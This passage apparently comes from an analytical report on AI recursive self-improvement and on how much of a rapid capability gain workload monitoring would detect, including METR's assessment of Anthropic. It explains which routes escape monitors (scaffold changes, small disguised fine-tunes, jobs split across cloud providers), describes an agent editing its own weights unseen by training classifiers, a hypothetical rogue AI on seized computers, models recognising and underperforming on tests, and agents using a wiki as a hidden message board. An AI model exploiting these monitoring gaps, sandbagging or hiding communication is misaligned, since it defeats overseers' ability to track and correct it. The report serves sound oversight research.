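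The agents had four rounds to improve each repair. Sonnet's average gain fell from 15.6 percentage points to 6.8 and then 2.9, and Haiku's fell from 9.7 to 3.6 and then 3.3. Part of this decline occurred because the agents stopped working on a bug once they had fixed it, which left only the harder ones, so the figures don't necessarily show that the agents were approaching a limit. Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the feedback. Sonnet solved 85–89% of the tasks and Haiku 44–49%, where solving a task meant passing at least 60% of its tests.

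Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also found that the amount of code changed usually fell over the course of 401 real programming sessions with AI. It fell similarly for human programmers before AI tools existed, so the pattern doesn't show that fixed weights were the cause. They propose testing this directly by keeping the model fixed and adding tools one at a time, but they have not run the experiment.

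### What self-modifying agents show about the limit

The experiments on self-modifying agents show that the limit can be far above an agent's starting point. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) compares several systems, including two described earlier that more than doubled their scores on parts of SWE-bench Verified. These agents kept their models fixed, so the results support the idea that a new scaffold can let the same model find solutions it couldn't find before.

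Newer models seem to have contributed more than scaffold search to the improvement from one system to the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine finished at 50%. The model that Liu and colleagues used scored 68.3% before they changed anything, and their system then added ten points. The two studies used different selections of tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable.

*SIA* tests more directly what happens when scaffold changes stop helping. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When progress stalled, the agent switched to training gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning and LoRA.

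| Task | Start | Best result from scaffold changes | Best result after LoRA training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the criminal charge in Chinese court cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a GPU program (lower is better) | About 14,300 microseconds | 12,483 microseconds | 1,017 microseconds |
| Removing noise from data on gene activity (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

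LoRA training raised all three results without a new large run. But scaffold changes may have stopped helping before they reached the limit of what the original weights could do. On the gene data, the gain came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. The original model could presumably have written those lines with a suitable prompt, but the scaffold search never tried them. The experiment also did not test whether a longer scaffold search would have found the same improvements.

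An AI may be able to change its weights without training. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent with 27 billion weights that studied records of its own work and found a habit that wasted about a third of its steps. The agent traced the habit to one direction in its internal calculations and weakened that direction with a rank-one change to a single layer. The change was still in place several nights later. Smaller models from the same family could not do this. The one with 4 billion weights tried an edit, found that it made performance worse, and undid it. The successful edit fixed only one habit, but a classifier that looks for training would probably have missed it.

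Developers may not be able to repeat small weight updates indefinitely. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that in SEAL, where a model writes its own fine-tuning examples, performance on earlier tasks declined as updates accumulated. Ren and colleagues note in their survey that changes to a scaffold avoid this risk.

### Estimates of a software-driven acceleration

The experiments above cover particular tasks. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how far software could improve AI in general. Their scenario begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays constant, so all further progress comes from software. They count better pretraining methods, fine-tuning, scaffolds and heavier use of inference as software.

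They measure the result in years of progress at the recent rate. They assume that software has produced half of that progress and additional computing power the other half, so three years of progress would require six years' worth of software improvements. They estimate these probabilities:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
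| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The one-year figures depend mostly on a guess about how much faster software research becomes when AI takes over. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely. If research then stayed at its new speed, three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of 6, and ten years would require 20. The chances of those speed-ups are:

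- ln(32 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(32 ÷ 2) ≈ 60%
- ln(32 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(32 ÷ 2) ≈ 17%

These are almost the same as the model's results, so further acceleration adds little to the one-year estimates. Acceleration matters more over four months, where a constant speed would give only a 21% chance of three years' progress and no chance of ten.

Whether progress accelerates after the initial jump depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from data on image-recognition models and make five adjustments:

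| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts | 4 |
| Stop the growth of computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Keep the scale of the hardware fixed | 1.7 |
| Allow for improvements becoming harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Without the adjustment for fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts, the same steps would give an r of about 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. The middle forecast of acceleration therefore depends on continued gains from those methods. Davidson and Houlden warn that these gains might shrink quickly if the base model stays the same. They also stress how uncertain r is, and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

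Retraining barely changes their results. The chance of three years' progress within a year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of ten years' progress is 19% with it and 17% without. At their middle estimates, software must double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling makes little difference. Retraining also softens the slowdown when r is below 1, because a developer can let its runs get longer again. But this version assumes, like Davidson's first analysis, that runs shorten as progress speeds up, so it does not rule out the long delay in his simulation, where AI takes over research while runs still last 100 days.

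A shortage of good training data could also slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems would eventually have to create better data than human experts can provide, and learn new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations that exist for current ones. Each step might then take, say, 50% longer than it otherwise would, but could still be faster than the one before. The essay concludes that data problems probably wouldn't more than double the total time.

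The same essay treats scale-dependent algorithms as a more serious obstacle, because they could halve r. Halving the middle estimate of 1.2 would give 0.6, which is too low for acceleration. But that estimate already includes a large reduction for hardware of a fixed scale, so halving it might count the same problem twice.

### Whether AI progress can already sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI is already improving research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In their model, this happens if:

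return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They estimate the first term as 1, because research effort and training efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the third term as 6.5, which means that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

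The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if they are right, that is only 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

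Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect of each point is growing. They call the calculation very rough. Their model also applies better algorithms immediately, without waiting for a training run, so it does not include the delays Davidson studied.

Progress could still speed up for a while without meeting this condition. Suppose a process has two stages that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 hours to 55, but further improvements to that stage could never bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making inference more efficient or getting better results from an existing model. The resulting speed-up would come largely from improvements that need no conspicuous training run, and would end when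 harder problems, such as designing a better model architecture, limited further progress.

A METR experiment found a similar pattern on a small scale when AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only some of them. If a more capable model can find improvements that earlier models could not, each new model would bring a burst of progress, and cheap improvements would mainly fill the time between large training runs.

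Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found so many algorithms that need large runs because their computing power kept growing. Developers who could not train larger models would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, so the pattern may not last. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers say that none of the evidence for an early end to acceleration is overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

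## Estimating how much of a rapid gain monitoring would see

Nobody knows how far an AI system can improve between large training runs. But someone assessing a particular gain can still estimate how much of it came from workloads that monitors would have noticed. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a period and list the routes by which the system improved during it.
2. Estimate each route's compute-equivalent gain, c, using the same test for all of them.
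3. Estimate the probability, p, that monitors would notice each route's workload in time to do something about it.
4. Combine the estimates:

visible share = Σ p·log(c) ÷ Σ log(c)

Σ means summing over all the routes. The formula uses logarithms because gains from different routes multiply. If one route gives a gain of 8 times and another a gain of 4 times, together they give 32 times, or five doublings, with three from the first route and two from the second. The visible share is the proportion of all the doublings that monitors could expect to trace to workloads they had noticed.

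The words "in time" matter in the third step. The *s1* fine-tune took 26 minutes, so a cloud provider that reviewed its records monthly could identify such a job correctly but weeks late.

### A year and three weeks

The gains and probabilities in this example are illustrative. Over a year, a developer uses four routes:

| Route | Gain (c) | Doublings | Chance of notice (p) | Doublings from noticed workloads |
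|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 | 3.32 | 0.99 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 5 | 2.32 | 0.9 | 2.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Scaffold | 5 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, before rounding | 500 | 8.97 | | 5.78 |

The visible share is 5.78 ÷ 8.97, or about 64%. The probability for pretraining is close to the telemetry detection rate for training on several chips, and the probability for fine-tuning is close to the rate for the hardest disguised LoRA runs. Those detection rates come from test machines and could be quite different in a working data centre.

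Now suppose the gain takes three weeks, and the developer has time only for the fine-tuning and the new scaffold. Together they give a tenfold gain, or 3.32 doublings. Monitors can expect to notice 0.40 of those doublings, a visible share of 12%.

The visible share is an average, so it differs from the chance that monitors notice anything. If they notice or miss each route independently, the chance that they miss all four in the year is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.06%. Over the three weeks, that chance is 60%. The 12% averages a 40% chance of noticing the fine-tune, which accounts for 30% of the gain, with a 60% chance of noticing nothing. Even if monitors notice the fine-tune, an inspector who asks about it learns of only a twofold improvement in a system that has improved tenfold.

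The percentages can mislead, because monitors miss almost the same amount of improvement in both examples. On average, they miss 3.19 doublings (a factor of about 9) in the year-long example and 2.92 doublings (a factor of about 8) in the three-week example.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Visible share over a year | Visible share over three weeks |
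|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 12% |
| Chance of noticing pretraining falls from 0.99 to 0.5 | 46% | – |
| Chance of noticing RL falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 54% | – |
| Chance of noticing fine-tuning rises from 0.4 to 0.9 | 70% | 27% |
| Scaffold gain is 2 instead of 5 | 76% | 20% |
| Scaffold gain is 20 instead of 5 | 53% | 8% |
| Chance of noticing scaffold changes rises from 0 to 0.3 | 72% | 33% |

Each probability matters in proportion to the share of the doublings its route supplies. Pretraining supplies 37% of them over the year, so raising its chance of being noticed by 0.1 would add 3.7 percentage points to the expected share of the gain that monitoring would see. Fine-tuning supplies only 11%, so the same increase would add 1.1 points.

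Even perfect detection of fine-tuning would make only 30% of a three-week gain visible, because the scaffold supplies the rest. Better training classifiers therefore can't help much with a gain of this kind. The scaffold's gain accounts for most of the uncertainty and has the weakest evidence. Davidson and colleagues' estimates date from 2023, and newer experiments with self-improving agents report test scores, not compute-equivalent gains.

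A factor of 5 may well be too high for a finished model that already has a good scaffold. With a factor of 1.5, the visible share over three weeks would be 25%, but the total gain would be only threefold.

### Seen, recognised and measured

The chance of notice combines two separate questions: whether monitors detect the computing at all, and whether they recognise it as work that improves an AI system. Here is one way to split the probabilities in the example:

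| Route | Chance of detecting the computing | Chance of recognising its purpose | Chance of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RL | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Scaffold | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Telemetry from more machines could raise the 0.5 for fine-tuning, but it would not help with the scaffold, because monitors already see those chips working and mistake the work for ordinary inference.

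Recognition also depends on how readily the monitor raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier to give a probability that a chip is training, and the user sets the probability threshold for raising an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to choose a higher one to avoid troubling legitimate customers. The value of p could therefore differ between two monitors using the same equipment.

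A third question is how much the workload improved the model, which the formula leaves out. It counts the whole tenfold gain from pretraining as visible once monitors notice the run, even though they can measure only the run's size. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model's overall capability as training compute, which draws power, multiplied by "compute multipliers", which don't. "Compute multipliers" is Anthropic's term for better algorithms and architectures.

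If half of the pretraining gain, measured in doublings, came from better methods, the factor of 10 would consist of 3.16 from a larger run and 3.16 from efficiency. Monitors would then be able to account for:

- **Pretraining:** 1.66 doublings × 0.99 = 1.64
- **RL:** 2.09
- **Fine-tuning:** 0.40
- **Total:** 4.13 of 8.97 doublings, or 46%

Splitting the RL gain in the same way would bring the figure down to 34%.

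AI systems are already good at finding some improvements of this kind. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A real training run has much less room for such gains. The chips in the 10^26 FLOP example already work at 40% of their peak speed, so faster code for the same calculation could speed up the run by a factor of 2.5 at most. A larger gain would require number formats with fewer bits or a change to the calculation.

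### How the setting changes the estimate

#### A company's declared data centre

Inspectors know where the site is and how much power it can draw, so large runs are hard to miss. Monitoring also relies on the chip readings being genuine, which is a weak assumption because the company controls the software that reports them.

Inspectors who distrusted the chip readings could still put their own meter on the main power supply. Suppose the meter was as likely as the chip readings to detect pretraining and RL, but could never detect a small fine-tune. The visible share of the gain would fall only from 64% to 60% over the year, but from 12% to zero over the three weeks. The estimate also assumes that the company has declared all its sites.

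#### Rented cloud machines

Readings from a cloud provider are easier to trust because the customer has no control over them. It is harder to recognise which fine-tunes matter, because many customers fine-tune models for ordinary reasons. If a provider's classifier caught 99% of fine-tunes but its staff could investigate only one in twenty, the chance of noticing an important one would be about 5%, and the visible share of the gain over three weeks would be 1.5%.

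Each provider also sees only its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari point out that if a customer divides a training run among several providers, adding up the parts works only if every provider correctly classifies the jobs it hosts. A customer who improves a scaffold around somebody else's model may rent no AI chips.

#### An AI on computers it was not given

The third setting is an AI system that runs on machines without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, described in the organization's *Progress Report* (2026), examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

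The procedure fails at the first step when monitors don't know a system exists, because they can't list the routes it uses. Monitoring also depends on someone having identified the relevant chips and on the owner accounting for their use. Neither is true of an ordinary company's computers, which no AI regulator watches.

An AI running on computers it had taken over would have fewer ways to improve itself. A large pretraining run needs thousands of closely connected chips, and taking over that many would probably attract attention quickly. Changing its scaffold would be easiest, though it could also run small fine-tunes if it had access to a model's weights. Workload monitoring would probably detect almost none of the resulting gain. The computers' owner might still notice signs such as an unexplained bill or an unfamiliar account. If the AI relied on a company's model, its requests would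 reach that company's servers, where the company could look for them.

### Common errors

#### Counting the same gain twice

Separately measured gains often overlap. In the year-long example they multiply to 500, but a test of the finished system might show a gain of only 100, perhaps because RL and the new scaffold both made it check its work.

An assessor then has to decide how to divide the credit between the routes. Leaving out the scaffold's gain gives a visible share of 87%, leaving out the RL gain gives 56%, and dividing the overlap equally gives 71%. All three are defensible, so the estimate is best given as a range. Testing the system with each improvement removed would show how large the overlap is, though not how to divide it.

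A similar mistake is to count a better training algorithm in two rows of the table, once as the work of AI researchers and again as part of the pretraining run that uses it.

#### Treating a fixed model as a fixed capability

An inspector might confirm that a model's weights are unchanged and conclude that the system has not improved. In the three-week example, this amounts to setting the scaffold's gain to 1, which would make the visible share appear to be 40% instead of 12% and the total gain twofold instead of tenfold.

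Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish three things that assessments often treat as one: searching harder with the same system, training the model while it is in use, and rewriting the scaffold. Comparing the model's weights over time would reveal the training but not the other two.

An assessor also cannot measure a scaffold's gain on one model and reuse the figure for another. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process as it worked. This did better than processes designed in advance when the model was strong, but worse when it was of medium strength.

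#### Reading silence as safety

Silence from monitors is good evidence only when they would probably have noticed the activity. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a rapid gain has occurred, and monitors then raise no alarm. Ignoring false alarms, the updated chance depends on the route:

| Route behind the possible gain | Chance of silence if the gain occurred | Updated chance of a gain |
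|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining run | 1% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning and a scaffold | 60% | 13% |
| Scaffold only | 100% | 20% |

For a large pretraining run, silence all but settles the question. For a scaffold it makes no difference.

Silence from companies can be just as uninformative. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before the public did.

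### Repeated capability tests

Testing the system itself avoids the problem of recognising workloads. If an evaluator gives a system the same test before and after a period, the difference includes every route, visible or not. Comparing it with what the known training runs can explain gives an estimate of the rest:

unexplained share = 1 − log(gain from known runs) ÷ log(total gain)

If tests show a tenfold gain and inspectors know of a fine-tune worth a factor of 2, 70% of the gain is unexplained on a logarithmic scale. To calculate this share, the evaluator has to convert test scores into compute-equivalent gains, which requires comparable models of different sizes.

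The tests also have to be frequent. If an evaluator tests a system every six months and a gain comes at a random time, the average wait until the next test is three months. With weekly tests it is three or four days.

METR's time-horizon tests are among the best-known repeated measurements. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, then see how long the tasks can get before AI models start to fail. METR's original 2025 study found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the tests in November and warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue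 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

On the new tasks, models continued to improve exponentially at some work, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Someone who tested only coding could therefore report a very large gain even if tests of research judgment showed only a small one.

Kinniment and colleagues tested public models. Outside evaluators who can't test unreleased models will miss whatever has changed since the last release. They may also use far less computing power on each task than the company does, which would make the system look weaker than it is when the company runs it.

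Models could also behave differently if they recognise a test. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor report on 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something in the set-up looks fake. This is mainly a problem for alignment tests, but a model that deliberately did poorly on a capability test would hide the kind of gain an evaluator was looking for.

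### Logs of scaffold changes

A scaffold is software, so developers can keep a dated record of every change to it. The self-improving agents described earlier already worked this way, since each new version started as a copy of an older one. An evaluator with those copies and the original model could run the same test on each version to find out when the system improved and by how much.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would work similarly, adding tools to a fixed model one at a time. They would measure the gain from each round and how many tasks the agent can solve at all when given many attempts. The second measure would help show whether a change lets the agent reach new solutions or only makes it more reliable. Until someone runs the experiment, there is no evidence about how well such audits would work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect false alarms, because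 a scaffold can gain new tools without the agent getting much better.

Inspectors would have too many changes to read them all. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and the company's engineers now add code much faster than before. Inspectors would have to rely on automated tests, or concentrate on the scaffolds that a company's own research agents use. A log also covers only the changes that pass through it, so it is of little use against a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

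### Records of how much AI does

A company's own records show how much inference its research agents use, which power meters and chip readings do not. For example, such records reveal that use at OpenAI rose from about $150 to $2,400 per researcher per day between June and October 2026. But they measure effort, which can grow without producing much.

Monitors could also measure output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents became common. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase would speed up research. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and every model he tried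 gave a more than twofold speed-up. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

Asking researchers how much faster they work is less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic staff have since put the speed-up from internal models at about 12 times, according to Cotra. Estimates range from 2 to 12 times, so these measures are better at showing that something has changed than how much.

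### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator inside a company can compare all these signals with one another and with the company's training runs. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage in which METR says Anthropic provided figures on pretraining, RL, the computing used for each, and the test scores of unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR relies on donations and took no payment, but that AI companies give it free use of their models.

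#### What METR found

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The measured speedup was 1.9 times, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

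Access to unreleased models helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. In his view, the internal models rule this out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points to the value of recording the date on which a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date puts models that were never released to the public on the same timeline as those that were.

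The most important finding for workload monitoring concerns training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Suppose training compute and better software had each produced half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If overall progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

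- **Before:** 0.5 from training compute + 0.5 from software = 1
- **After:** 0.5 from training compute + 1.5 from software = 2

If software advances three times as fast, the top of Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, the share of progress due to training compute falls from 50% to 25%. Even a monitor that measured every training run perfectly would detect no acceleration, because training compute would be growing no faster than before.

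#### How much of it came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated what this implies for researchers. In her simple model, research effort and computing for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of software progress with the same computing would take nine times (3²) as much effort. Her range is four to nine times. She thinks the speed-up needed today may be about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

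Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ (research effort)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

If research effort and computing both tripled, progress would be three times as fast. If only research effort tripled, progress would be 1.8 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the extra effort therefore accounts for 55% of the threefold acceleration and the extra computing for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a share of 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

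The disagreement affects how much monitors could see. Experiments use chips, so if Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration did show up in computing use, though spread across many jobs that look like any other research. He argues that this favours rules limiting how much computing a company can use for research. Such limits would accomplish less if AI labour caused nearly all of the acceleration, although even in Cotra's model researchers need computing to test their ideas.

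#### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that does not depend on the size of any training run. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In principle, this threshold would cover gains from every route. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon reach the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already has.

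Checking the threshold requires data that only the company holds. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

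#### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since rivals could use a description of how a company trains better models with the same computing power. But the redactions also remove the evidence outsiders would need to judge gains that monitoring power use would miss.

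METR negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. It had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, so a reader with full access might still disagree with its conclusions.

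METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to Brinsa, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models. It could therefore check whether Anthropic's figures were consistent with each other, but it did not repeat the tests behind them. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version.
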